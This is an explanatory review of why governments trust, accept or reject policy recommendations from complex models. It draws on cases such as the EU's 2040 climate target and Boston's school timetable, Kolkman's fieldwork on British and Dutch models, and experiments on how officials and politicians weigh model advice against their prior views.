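# Trust in policy recommendations made by complex models, and the explanations that make them credible

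## What is a model's policy recommendation, and what does it mean to trust one?

Governments and other public bodies use computer models to help them choose between courses of action. A model here is any program that turns data and assumptions into a result, such as a forecast of emissions, a school timetable, a list of houses to inspect, or a page of advice. When the result proposes a course of public action, or ranks one option first, it is a policy recommendation. A person or board usually decides whether to adopt it, but can seldom check the program line by line and so has to judge how far to rely on it.

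Two research traditions are relevant to that judgement. Environmental scientists have asked why governments ignore models that took years to build, and computer scientists have asked why people accept wrong advice from machines or reject correct advice. The two groups share only some of their vocabulary, so the terms need some care.

### Where recommendations come from

The most familiar source is simulation, in which analysts model a system, run the model for each of several options and compare the results. The European Union used simulations to help set its climate target for 2040. The European Commission, which drafts EU law, weighed three levels of cuts in greenhouse gases relative to 1990: up to 80%, 85 to 90%, and 90 to 95%. According to *Europe 2024*, a page from the international energy-modelling programme IEA-ETSAP, the Commission's analysts used three established models of the energy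 system and looked for findings the models had in common. The Commission recommended 90%. According to its *2040 climate target* page, the EU made that figure binding in March 2026, with 85 points to come from domestic cuts and up to 5 from international carbon credits.

People give an optimiser an objective and some limits, rather than a list of options, and it searches an enormous number of possible plans for the ones that score best. Boston's public schools have tried this twice, with very different results. The city staggers school hours so that one bus can serve several schools, and planning the routes used to take ten people two months of overtime. *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, describes an MIT team's algorithm that could route 25,000 students in half an hour. The district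 used it in 2017 and cut 50 buses.

The same team then built a tool to set all the schools' opening hours together. The district's new timetable would have given high school students more sleep, but it would have started some elementary schools about two hours earlier. CBS News' *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests* quotes a group of parents who called it an assault on working families. The superintendent shelved the plan on 22 December 2017. In a letter quoted in GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017), the superintendent admitted "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

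Some recommendations come from a rule that a computer has worked out by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions in a simulated world, receives a score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour over many rounds to raise that score. Researchers have trained rules like this on simulated pandemics. The result is a standing instruction (when conditions look like this, do that) rather than a single plan. Computer scientists call such a rule a "policy", which causes confusion because a paper on "policy optimisation" may have nothing to do with government. "Learned decision rule" is a safer name, and it reserves "policy" for government policy.

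Predictive models score people or places by risk, and an agency sends its limited staff to those at the top of the list. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, draw on more than a hundred projects with public agencies and non-profits. They mention a team of rental inspectors that could visit only about 300 buildings a month, and a mental health programme with staff for 200 people at a time. They also give an example in which 5% of households have lead hazards, and 30% of the households a model selects have them. The model finds hazards at six times the rate of random inspection, but seven out of ten visits still find none. A risk score is a forecast that becomes a recommendation when somebody attaches an action to it.

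The newest source of policy recommendations is the language model, a program such as ChatGPT that answers questions in ordinary prose. Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT for policy advice when he was the UK's technology secretary, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, do not use chatbots for ministerial work. Ireland's enterprise department lets staff use AI to support decisions but tells them to make their own value judgements, according to The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026).

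Much of what governments do with AI is clerical. The British tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, at a cost of £240 plus 22 hours of expert checking. These are the government's figures, as reported in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Sorting responses is not the same as recommending a policy, although the choice of themes can influence what a minister thinks the public wants. Advice from a chatbot, unlike the Boston timetable, has no written objective that an official can look up and dispute.

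### The people around a model

Amarasinghe and colleagues identify four groups of people connected to a model in public service. Analysts build and run it. Decision-makers decide whether the organisation will use it or adopt its recommendations. Frontline staff, such as social workers and inspectors, act on its output case by case and may override it. The fourth group is the people affected by the decisions, who may never see the model.

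Their running example is a system that flags police officers at risk of misconduct. A single explanation is unlikely to serve everyone involved. The senior officer who approves the system wants to know whether the factors behind the scores are reasonable in general. The internal affairs division wants to know whether to believe a particular flag and what to do about it. The flagged officer wants to know whether the records are accurate and what would lower the score.

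Job titles are only a rough guide to what people need, though. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, point out that a doctor and a patient may both count as "consumers" of a medical model while knowing different things. They prefer to ask what a person knows from study, from using tools and from life experience, and whether that knowledge concerns machine learning, the subject matter or the wider social setting. By that standard, a Boston parent was an expert on who would be at home when a seven-year-old got off the bus, which was one part of the timetable problem. Everyone with a claim to be heard is a "stakeholder", which *Black Boxes and the Role of Modeling in Environmental Policy Making* (2021) defines as any person, group or organisation involved in a course of action or affected by it.

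### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a model's recommendation when it could be wrong. A model is trustworthy if it deserves that trust for the decision at hand. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill illustrates the difference with Bernard Madoff, a fraudster whose victims trusted him with their savings. She concludes that we should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust, and that placing trust well means asking whether someone is competent, honest and reliable.

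The statistician David Spiegelhalter (2018), in *Trustworthy Algorithms*, applied this to software. He argued that organisations should try to demonstrate trustworthiness rather than increase trust, both in a system's claims and in people's claims about it. In the lead example, "this house probably has a hazard" is a claim by the system, "30% of the houses it picks have one" is a claim about the system, and either can be false while the other is true.

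Reliance is how people act on advice, whether they follow it, adjust it or reject it. It can differ from trust, since an official may have to use a system they doubt. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, warn that researchers have often measured trust, usually with a questionnaire, and mistakenly treated the result as evidence about appropriate reliance.

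A simple count of how often people follow advice doesn't either. Two imaginary officials, Adams and Brown, each receive the same 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision.

| | Adams | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a right recommendation | 70 | 60 |
| Follows a wrong recommendation (overreliance) | 5 | 15 |
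| Rejects a right recommendation (underreliance) | 10 | 20 |
| Rejects a wrong recommendation | 15 | 5 |
| **Recommendations followed** | **75** | **75** |
| **Right decisions** | **85** | **65** |

Both follow 75 recommendations. Adams makes 85 right decisions, five more than an official who followed every recommendation. Brown makes 65, the number expected from choosing 75 recommendations at random, which would on average include three quarters of the 80 right ones and three quarters of the 20 wrong ones. An official who follows 75 could make anywhere from 55 to 95 right decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point with advice that is right two thirds of the time. People who follow it two thirds of the time can be right in every case or in only one case out of three.

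In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, because following advice one already agreed with doesn't show reliance. They split a person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following too much or too little advice overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

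We can apply this loosely to the table by supposing that the files held enough information for a perfect score. Adams and Brown should each have followed 80 recommendations but followed only 75, so each has a reliance loss of at least 5 right decisions. The rest of the gap to 100 is discrimination loss, which is 10 decisions for Adams and 30 for Brown. The two losses have different remedies. Someone who misjudges a model's accuracy may only need to hear the accuracy figure, but Brown needs help, or a reason, to look harder at individual cases.

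Real people can behave much like Brown. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials, and participants saw its advice in displays of varying richness. They overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, so they decided correctly about 64% of the time and would have done better to accept everything. Between two of the display conditions, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice that they caught fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People had become more willing to follow advice, but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Because most of the advice was right, following more of it still raised the number of correct decisions, and anyone who looked only at that total would have wrongly concluded that the display had improved people's judgement.

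Most of this evidence is limited because the participants were very different from ministers and senior officials. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and only two used people with expertise in the subject or in AI.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Credibility is how believable a recommendation appears to a given audience. Yilmaz and Liu (2020) note in *Model credibility revisited* that users with different goals may place different levels of trust in two equally accurate models. People who know the subject ask harder questions of a model, while those unfamiliar with the subject tend to find the model credible, which is worrying because they are the least able to spot a mistake.

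Modellers have traditionally focused on credibility. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied water management, farm research, fisheries and El Niño forecasts, and concluded that this focus was too narrow. To influence a decision, information also needs salience and legitimacy. Salience is relevance to the choice that somebody actually faces. Farmers, for example, need to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Legitimacy is the perceived fairness of the process, including who took part and whose concerns counted. A serious failure on any one of the three can make the whole effort fail. The parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it answered questions they had not asked. In the early years of the UN's climate panel, participants from developing countries objected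 that the process included too few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world.

Few decision-makers can assess a model's equations, so they tend to judge its credibility by who made it, which organisations endorse it and whether it has been right before. This is sensible up to a point, but it can lead them to trust a bad model because it has a good reputation.

Improving one quality of a model can damage another. *A checklist for model credibility, salience, and legitimacy* (van Voorn, Verburg and colleagues, 2016) traces two decades of the Nature Outlook, a recurring assessment for the Dutch government. Its scientists made their models more and more complex to make them credible. Eventually the simulations took so long to run that the researchers began to question their relevance. They switched to faster, simplified models and added topics that politicians had begun to care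 about, such as the recreational value of nature areas. But they didn't have enough time and money to test the additions, so credibility suffered.

Boston fits the scheme fairly well. The protests that the local press reported were about family schedules and who would pay for after-school care, and had little to do with the algorithm's mathematics.

### Models people can read, and explanations added later

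There are two broad ways to show people why a model recommends what it does. One is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read its workings directly. An example is a scorecard that adds two points for a building from before 1950 and three for an earlier violation. The other way is to keep a complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after the model is built.

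A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model, so it needs its own check. Fidelity is how closely the explanation's predictions match the model's. Suppose analysts summarize a complex lead-hazard model in four short rules, run both on 1,000 houses, and find that they agree on 930. The fidelity is 93%. On the other 70 houses, the rules give a reason that was not the model's. Analysts can calculate fidelity without inspecting any houses, so a summary can have almost perfect fidelity to a model that is wrong most of the time.

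Readability also depends on the reader. Amarasinghe and colleagues observe that a police commander can understand "number of recent investigations" as a risk factor but cannot use a statistical composite of arrest data. Scientists may have written every equation in a climate or fisheries simulation from known processes, but *Black Boxes and the Role of Modeling in Environmental Policy Making* argues that such models have become so complex that they are effectively opaque to policymakers.

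### Why policy advice is hard to check

A policy recommendation is harder to check than a weather forecast because it compares several options, and only one of them is carried out. Boston's new school hours never took effect, so nobody will find out how much longer teenagers would have slept, and if they had taken effect, nobody would have seen the same year under the old hours. A list of houses to inspect has the same problem, because inspectors learn what was in the houses they visited and little about those they skipped. An agency can reduce this problem by inspecting some houses at random, but the EU cannot run a similar experiment by randomly assigning half the continent a weaker climate target.

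Feedback is also slow. The EU adopted its 2040 target fourteen years in advance. By then, most of the people who weighed the recommendation will have left their jobs, and wars, recessions and inventions that nobody put into the models will have affected emissions. If Europe misses the target, the models may have been wrong, or governments may not have done what the models assumed. Yilmaz and Liu add that the usual test of a simulation, comparing its output with observations, may be impossible where data are missing, as they often are for strategic decisions under uncertainty.

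A recommendation also depends on value judgements. The MIT team's tool looked for timetables on an efficiency frontier, where no criterion can improve unless another gets worse. Computation can find the frontier, but choosing a point on it means deciding how much a teenager's sleep should count against a parent's childcare bill, and two well-informed people can disagree about that without either making an error. Boston's school committee later approved a list of measurable objectives for future timetables, which at least put the value judgement in writing, where parents could argue with it.

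Adams and Brown's table is therefore simpler than real policy decisions. It has a row for wrong recommendations because the correct answers were known. Researchers who study reliance choose tasks with known answers because they could not otherwise count cases of overreliance. A minister setting a climate target or a school timetable has no such answers, and may never learn whether rejecting the recommendation was a mistake.

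## Why do governments accept some models and reject others?

Officials can seldom know what would have happened had they not followed a model's recommendation, so they need other grounds for deciding whether to use the model. Kolkman (2020), in *Is public accountability possible in algorithmic policymaking*, summarises two and a half years of fieldwork among people who build and use models in the British and Dutch governments. His focus shifted during the research from what makes such models useful to why people believe them.

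### Eight models in daily use

Nobody keeps a complete register of the models that inform public policy, so Kolkman and three colleagues compiled a list of 660 from web searches, online archives and a UK Treasury review. They approached the owners of 20 models, chosen to vary as much as possible in age, technique, purpose, country and host organisation. They gained access to eight, five in the UK and three in the Netherlands. The eight include Pensim2, which simulates pension reforms for the UK's Department for Work and Pensions; SAFFIER II, which forecasts the Dutch economy for the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis; and the 2050 calculator, a British tool for comparing ways to cut emissions.

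The researchers counted a model as accepted only if people used it routinely as a recognised part of their jobs. It was not enough that a developer had delivered the model or that staff had trained on it or tried it once. The researchers conducted 34 interviews with developers and policy analysts, read 41 documents and watched people at work. They attributed a criterion to a model only when it came up in two separate sources, and they ended with eleven criteria.

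| Criterion | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | People think the model is valid | Public Health England replaced a model that seemed to exaggerate the effect of its anti-smoking campaigns |
| Tractability | Users can understand it | Staff wanted SAFFIER II to be simple enough for one person to comprehend |
| Efficiency | It gives answers quickly | Pensim2 had to produce figures on time |
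| Flexibility | Analysts can adapt it to new questions | Pensim2 had to accommodate new policy measures |
| Compatibility | It runs on familiar software | Analysts already knew the spreadsheet program behind the 2050 calculator |
| Transparency | Reviewers can inspect its workings and assumptions | Experts, though not every user, had to be able to follow UKTimes, an energy model |
| Consistency | Its results agree with earlier figures | Users of four models said that inconsistent results would breed scepticism |
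| Organisational conditions | Circumstances favour adoption | Senior officials expected no blame if the 2050 calculator failed |
| Advocates | Somebody influential supports it | One renowned individual backed the 2050 calculator |
| Reputation | People respect the developer | Quitsim's developer had to earn a reputation by validating the model's results |
| Participation | Users help to design it | Developers of the Retail Risk Index left users out and met with scepticism |

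Perceived quality was the most common criterion and came up in all eight cases. The interviews could establish that officials believed in a model, but not whether their belief was justified.

The team also looked for combinations of criteria, which they sorted into five groups: model characteristics (the first four rows of the table), supporting infrastructure (the next three), organisational factors (the next two), reputation, and participation. Each group could be present or absent, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, but four patterns were enough to cover all eight models. The two most common covered five models each, with some overlap. Both combined good model characteristics with good infrastructure and no organisational factors, plus either participation or reputation. This might mean that a respected developer can consult users less and still have its model accepted.

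It might also mean very little, because officials had already accepted all eight models. The technique gives each pattern a consistency score, which here is the share of models fitting the pattern that were accepted. Every pattern scored a perfect 1, but so would any other feature of the models. A rejected model could also have had a famous developer and satisfied users. Controversial models may also have been missing from the public lists the researchers started with.

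The fieldwork found one clear rejection. The Dutch planning bureau built a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, which derives the behaviour of a whole economy from the choices of households and firms, as a possible replacement for SAFFIER II. The bureau considered this type of model to be at the forefront of academic thinking, but still rejected it. Its staff would have needed one version for forecasts and another for comparing scenarios, and tests showed that the versions would contradict each other. The new model was also hard to explain to policymakers who were not economists. These were sensible reasons to keep SAFFIER II, given that the staff have to answer a minister's questions every week.

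### Reasons for disbelief that an explanation cannot remove

Explaining how a model works could plausibly help with three of the eleven criteria (quality, tractability and transparency), but it would help much less with the other eight.

Blame can affect whether officials accept a model. Participants said the 2050 calculator was adopted partly because senior policymakers could take credit if it succeeded and escape blame if it failed. An official who would be blamed for a failure has a reason to refuse a model even if they understand and believe it.

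Timing can be just as decisive. One of Kolkman's interviewees said that in the usual conversation an official wants an answer, the analyst says that quality checks will take 12 weeks, and the official needs the answer now. *Computational Modelling of Public Policy* (Gilbert, Ahrweiler and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that arrived on time. After the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, the British government banned farms from moving livestock for 20 days after any animal arrived. Farmers hated the rule. The environment department commissioned an analysis in September 2002 and needed it early the next year, before the spring trading season. The modellers had little data, so they built a simple model of the essentials and revised it repeatedly with a wide range of experts. They found that the time taken to detect the disease affected the size of an outbreak much more than the length of the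 ban did. The government cut the ban to six days in return for commitments from the industry.

A model's credibility also depends on consistency with its earlier figures. The Dutch bureau uses SAFFIER II to cost the agreement that parties sign when they form a coalition. When the bureau later includes a policy from that agreement in its forecasts, the new figures have to match the old ones to some degree. Correcting a mistake in the model may therefore make it less believable, even though it is more accurate, because the new figures differ from the earlier ones.

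The developer's reputation mattered in all six cases where an outside organisation built the model. A developer's own explanation of the equations is unlikely to persuade an official who doubts the developer.

Participants in the 2050 calculator case thought that showing policymakers how the model worked could reduce acceptance, because policymakers were sceptical of its simplifications. Nobody tested this, and the policymakers may have been right to be sceptical. If a simplification changes which option looks best, an explanation that reveals it should lower acceptance.

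### Four ways of judging credibility

Governments may accept a model that its users only partly believe. Pension forecasts reach decades ahead, and users of Pensim2 knew its figures were imprecise. One told Kolkman that "everyone sort of suspends their disbelief to some extent". The negotiators wanted a reform that was roughly cost-neutral, so they agreed to take the model "on trust" and to treat any package as near enough if it came out neutral in Pensim2. This gave them a single set of figures to negotiate over.

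*The usefulness of algorithmic models in policy making* (Kolkman, 2020) concludes that models are useful to governments mainly because they make options comparable. That is a good defence of an imprecise model, up to a point. If Pensim2 understated the cost of every package by £1 billion, it would still rank the packages correctly, but a package it scored as cost-neutral would really cost £1 billion. The negotiators were relying on the cost figure as well as the ranking.

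Kolkman groups the ways people judge a model's credibility into four kinds of practice: intuitive, formal, procedural and evaluative. In intuitive practices, people compare a model with what they already know, with a newspaper article or with another model. Anyone can do this, and most of his interviewees had no other direct way to judge a model because they never ran it themselves.

Staff at one organisation relied on intuition to overrule a model that forecast how many property deeds they would have to process. Conveyance deeds record sales and mortgage deeds record loans. Mortgages had always outnumbered sales, but the model forecast more sales than mortgages. Staff reasoned that every sale needed a mortgage, so they lowered the sales forecast to match the mortgage forecast. The model turned out to be right, so some buyers must have bought without a mortgage.

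The staff had some reason not to defer to the model. Another interviewee compared forecasts of conveyance deeds for 2005 to 2009 with the actual workload, and found them too low while the economy was growing and too high after the downturn. Checking strange results also helps analysts find real errors. A Pensim2 analyst described giving puzzling outputs "a good pounding" until somebody could explain them. But analysts who check only surprising results can miss errors that happen to match their expectations. Experiments have measured how strongly officials' prior views affect their reading of evidence.

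Formal practices for checking a model include comparing its forecasts with outcomes and sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes the model's assumptions and measures how much the output changes. Both require access to the model and the skill to run it. Even a skilled analyst may skip these checks if a single run takes hours.

Procedural practices record what the model is and who changed it. One team listed every change in a large spreadsheet, and a user or developer had to sign off on each stage. These records let colleagues check the model without rebuilding it, but they are little help to people who cannot understand them.

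In evaluative practices, outsiders compare a model with its alternatives and list its strengths and weaknesses. The Institute for Fiscal Studies and the US Congressional Budget Office both reviewed Pensim2, and later users could cite those reviews, although its developers had commissioned nothing as formal since. Publishing a model also invites outside scrutiny, but a developer of UKTimes, which is open to everyone, doubted that publishing it helped much, because few people can understand a model with hundreds of technologies.

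### Who gets to disagree with a model

People who can use more of these methods have more power over what the model is and how the government uses it. The methods take a long time to learn. One Pensim2 worksheet had thirteen settings full of abbreviations and jargon, and some people needed a year before they could run a model without help. Even then, their knowledge had gaps. Kolkman reports that one analyst knew how the parameters entered the calculation but had "no idea how those parameters were developed in the first place".

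Officials who work less closely with a model cannot easily contest an assumption or notice when an analyst changes one. They may not even hear that the experts disagree. For a 2007 impact assessment, the British government used an energy model called MARKAL to estimate the cost of meeting its climate targets. According to a modeller on another project, at least one experienced colleague thought this was an inappropriate use of the model and others thought it was great, but a minister who saw only the cost figure would not have known they disagreed.

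In the Netherlands, political parties try to design policies that get favourable results from SAFFIER II, and an interviewee complained that a brilliant idea was no use if it performed badly in the model. An arbitrary choice by a modeller could determine which policies a party proposes. But politicians who learn how the model treats their policies also gain some control over its results. *Rationality and politics of algorithms* similarly finds that big data helps analysts and decision-makers do a better job, but also gives them opportunities to pursue their own interests.

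Kolkman concludes that making models transparent to non-experts is difficult at best and perhaps impossible, and he favours a watchdog instead. He provides strong evidence that most people around these models understood little about them, but weaker evidence on whether they could have understood more, because he observed each organisation's existing explanations and did not try out better ones.

### Later studies of simulations

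Nigel Gilbert and colleagues list obstacles much like those above: short deadlines, rigid procurement, political values, and a habit of relying on familiar evidence when the stakes are high. Their list is not fully independent confirmation, because Gilbert was one of Kolkman's co-authors and the paper draws on its authors' own projects.

Research on agent-based models, which simulate many individual people, farms or firms and let them interact, provides better evidence about failure. *Making Sense of Collaborative Challenges in Agent-based Modelling for Policy-Making* (Belfrage, Lorig and Davidsson, presented at a 2022 workshop) reviewed 18 articles about projects that involved policymakers. It included only articles that reported difficulties in the collaboration, so its sample leans in the opposite direction from Kolkman's.

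Some of these difficulties arose because people didn't understand the models. In one farming project, stakeholders found the optimisation routines hard to follow and had less confidence in the results. European Commission officials who had commissioned a model of research funding wanted above all to understand it, and a good explanation would presumably have helped.

Other participants understood the results but disliked them. In a Chicago groundwater project, simulations indicated that the policies participants favoured would miss the sustainability goals in their own plan. The participants "closed ranks" and resisted using the model to challenge the plan. In another water project, the group had validated the simulation together, but two stakeholders would not reconsider their commitment to growth. They argued instead that the risk of running out of water would be much lower if conservation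 had begun decades earlier, which did not help anyone decide what to do next.

Epidemics gave modellers unusual influence and very little time. Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *How does policy modelling work in practice*, interviewed 27 modellers, scientific advisers and officials about COVID-19 in 12 countries and Hong Kong. Modellers who worked outside government needed someone inside it to advocate for their work or interpret it. The British modelling committee was chaired by an academic and a civil servant, and the civil servant could take findings to parts of government that the academics could not easily reach. The committee's staff agreed the heading of each slide with Cabinet Office officials, so that a minister who read only the headings would still get the right message.

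Hadley and colleagues also asked many interviewees what their biggest mistake was. One regretted letting policymakers express more certainty than the models justified. Others regretted relying on a single model or using worst-case scenarios to justify decisions, and one regretted playing down the models' predictions. Most of these are mistakes of too much belief or too much alarm, even though modellers complain that governments ignore them. The study left out countries whose governments made little or no use of modelling, so it has the same limitation as Kolkman's.

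### Do the findings apply to learned models?

Kolkman's eight models all started from a theory of how pensions or the economy worked, and their developers then fitted the parameters to data. An official could at least ask whether the theory made sense. None of the eight came from a pure machine-learning approach, which may produce a model with no such theory, leaving an official with only its outputs to judge.

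*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) follows one such model in Brazil's federal government over 15 months. Citizens had submitted more than 60,000 proposals to a national participation website, and a team built a program to sort them by theme. Like Consult, the British tool for sorting consultation responses, the program did not recommend a policy, but getting it accepted was much the same problem as for models that do.

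The team chose a method that learns from labelled examples partly because they could calculate accuracy scores for it. The scores did not settle whether the program was good enough, because nobody had agreed how accurate it needed to be. One participant expected "a high hit rate" without defining it. People who knew the subject looked at individual proposals and asked whether the assigned themes made sense, which is almost exactly Kolkman's intuitive practice. There was also a political judgement about whether the program was mature enough to release without damaging the website's credibility. The researchers reconstructed 17 criteria for the project's success and found that the team had formally recorded none of them.

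Organisational conditions mattered at least as much as in Kolkman's cases. The government body approved the work, but nobody powerful took responsibility for pushing it through. The team spent a long time negotiating for specialised processors, while a WhatsApp feature that was a new administration's top priority reportedly got a contract quickly. The electoral calendar then prevented the team from releasing a version it considered ready. The team adapted its categories from an official government vocabulary, partly because it would seem legitimate, even though a senior official called it the language of the administration and not of the citizen. Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence that the program went into service. They interviewed only six people, and the lead author belonged to the team, so the complaints about missing support come largely from people who wanted the project to succeed.

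*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused, cancelled or banned. It counts any technical system that helps or replaces human decisions, whether or not the system learned from data, and many of the 61 were facial recognition tools. Doubts within government about effectiveness contributed to 31 cases, criticism or protest from civil society to 26, critical media coverage to 24 and legal action to 19. A single case could have several causes. The researchers relied on experts and public documents, so they probably missed systems that agencies dropped quietly.

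Perceived quality evidently matters for rejection as well as acceptance. But none of Kolkman's eleven criteria mentions courts, journalists or protesters, probably because he interviewed people who worked with the models, not people affected by them. Outsiders can also overturn a decision long after officials made it. Agencies stopped 31 of the 61 systems after putting them into use. The Los Angeles police used PredPol, which predicts where crimes will occur, from 2009 to 2020, so a researcher who visited in 2015 would have recorded it as an accepted model.

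Governments can abandon even well-intentioned models. Amsterdam hoped its algorithm for detecting welfare fraud would avoid the discrimination of earlier systems, but the city gave it up, according to 1619 Education's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*.

Kolkman and van Maanen (2024), in *Algorithmic models through a representational lens*, compare SAFFIER II with the algorithm that England used to award school grades in place of exams in 2020 and then abandoned. They argue that a model's form affects how well it can respond to changes in the world, and so whether it stays in use. The staff who run SAFFIER II investigate results that look wrong and re-estimate the model as the economy changes. The grading algorithm was used for only one summer, and each of its mistakes affected an individual student who knew what grade to expect.

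## Do officials weigh a recommendation on its evidence or on what they already think?

Most of the officials Kolkman interviewed judged a model by comparing its results with what they already knew. Interviews cannot show how much this habit changes decisions, because the interviewer never sees what the same official would have done with different advice. Experiments can estimate this better, because researchers randomly vary the advice, or the evidence behind it, and compare how people respond.

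### Police officers and escape routes

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, sent an online experiment to about 400 Dutch police officers and analysed the answers of 124. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose one of two positions from which to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which position fitted professional judgement. For example, cash-machine robbers usually escape by motorway in fast cars, so the obvious position was the one near the motorway.

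In a two-by-two experiment, the researchers independently varied whether the advice matched professional judgement and whether it came with a short explanation. Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7, giving 294 ratings in all.

| Average trust | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice went against professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matched professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

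Advice that matched the officers' own judgement scored about 0.38 points higher, a gap that chance is unlikely to produce (p = 0.003). Explanations added about 0.13 points, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.328). Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow advice that confirms what they already thought, and that even a good explanation will not overturn their judgement.

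Even advice that went against officers' judgement scored above 4 for trust, the middle of the scale. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations runs from a loss of 0.13 points to a gain of 0.40, so explanations might matter as much as whether the advice matches officers' judgement. Nearly all the apparent gain came when the advice went against their judgement, which is when explanations are most needed, but that pattern could also be chance (p = 0.42). Trust was also only weakly linked to action. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following the system by about 28%, which would turn a 50% chance into 56%.

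The explanations also contained little information. Officers who got the motorway advice read that robbers often flee by motorway, which they already knew. Officers who got the other advice read that going there would stop the robbers fleeing into the neighbouring town. Neither explanation gave any idea of how often the system was right. The scenarios had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether officers who rejected the advice were making a mistake. Most earlier research on explanations in government had tested citizens, who may respond differently, so even a small study of working officers is useful.

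### Stereotypes and political loyalties

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for two biases in how people use advice in public decisions. Automation bias is following a computer's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Selective adherence is following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. Dutch participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

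The researchers found no automation bias, but the participants, who were members of the public, were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This was true whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor this selective adherence. A scandal had broken shortly before over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and the researchers suspect that it had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

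The evidence that prior views have an effect is stronger for elected politicians. In *The role of evidence in politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) tested 954 Danish politicians and found, as expected, that they resisted evidence that contradicted their attitudes. The researchers also expected more evidence to reduce this resistance, but it made the politicians' prior attitudes matter more.

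Christensen and Moynihan (2024), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, gave Danish local politicians performance data on public and private providers of schools and elder care. They required some of the politicians to justify their evaluations, expecting this to make them more careful. Those politicians relied more on their political attitudes and less on the data than the others did. Perhaps people who defend positions for a living respond to a request for reasons by defending what they already think. A rule that officials must justify every departure from a model's advice might therefore not improve their decisions.

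### What kind of evidence persuades officials

American local officials look more open-minded in an experiment that Bergan and colleagues describe in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* (2025). They recruited 232 elected officials, including mayors, council members and school board members, and showed each evidence on two of four policies. Conservatives tend to favour two of the policies (stand-your-ground self-defence laws and a crime-reduction strategy called focused deterrence), and liberals the other two (cash assistance and rent control). The researchers randomly assigned officials to see either strong evidence, from several studies with large samples, or weak evidence, from one small study or an anecdote.

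Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely moved it. The effect of ideology on how officials rated the evidence varied by policy. Conservatives were less persuaded by even the strong evidence on cash assistance, but on rent control the two sides differed only over the weak evidence. The strong and weak messages also differed in content. On cash assistance, the strong message summarised scholarly reviews finding that payments were not associated with people working less, while the weak one cited a news story about a small programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Some of the one-point gain may therefore come from what the evidence said rather than its quality.

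Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, separated such features with a conjoint experiment, which shows what drives a choice between options that differ in many ways. Participants compare two invented options, each described by a list of features, and say which they would pick, if either. The researchers set every feature at random, so over thousands of comparisons the programmes with a large effect and those with no effect have much the same mix of costs, locations and other features. If officials recommended 58% of the programmes with a large effect and 30% of those with no effect, the 28-point difference would have to come from the size of the effect.

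The team from the People Lab at Harvard emailed more than 227,000 local government employees in the United States, and 1,713 took part. Each participant compared four pairs of programmes for reducing evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. Each programme had 15 features.

| Change in a programme's description | Change in the chance that officials recommend it |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 points |
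| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | +8.9 points |
| Low cost instead of high | +5.7 points |
| Fits existing processes | +5.4 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | +4.2 points |
| Study of 5,000 people instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 points (could be chance) |

Officials gave a large effect the same weight whether it came from a randomised experiment or a focus group. They also rated studies that reported large effects as more rigorous, although the researchers had assigned the studies' methods at random. This is a halo effect, in which one good quality makes unrelated qualities look better.

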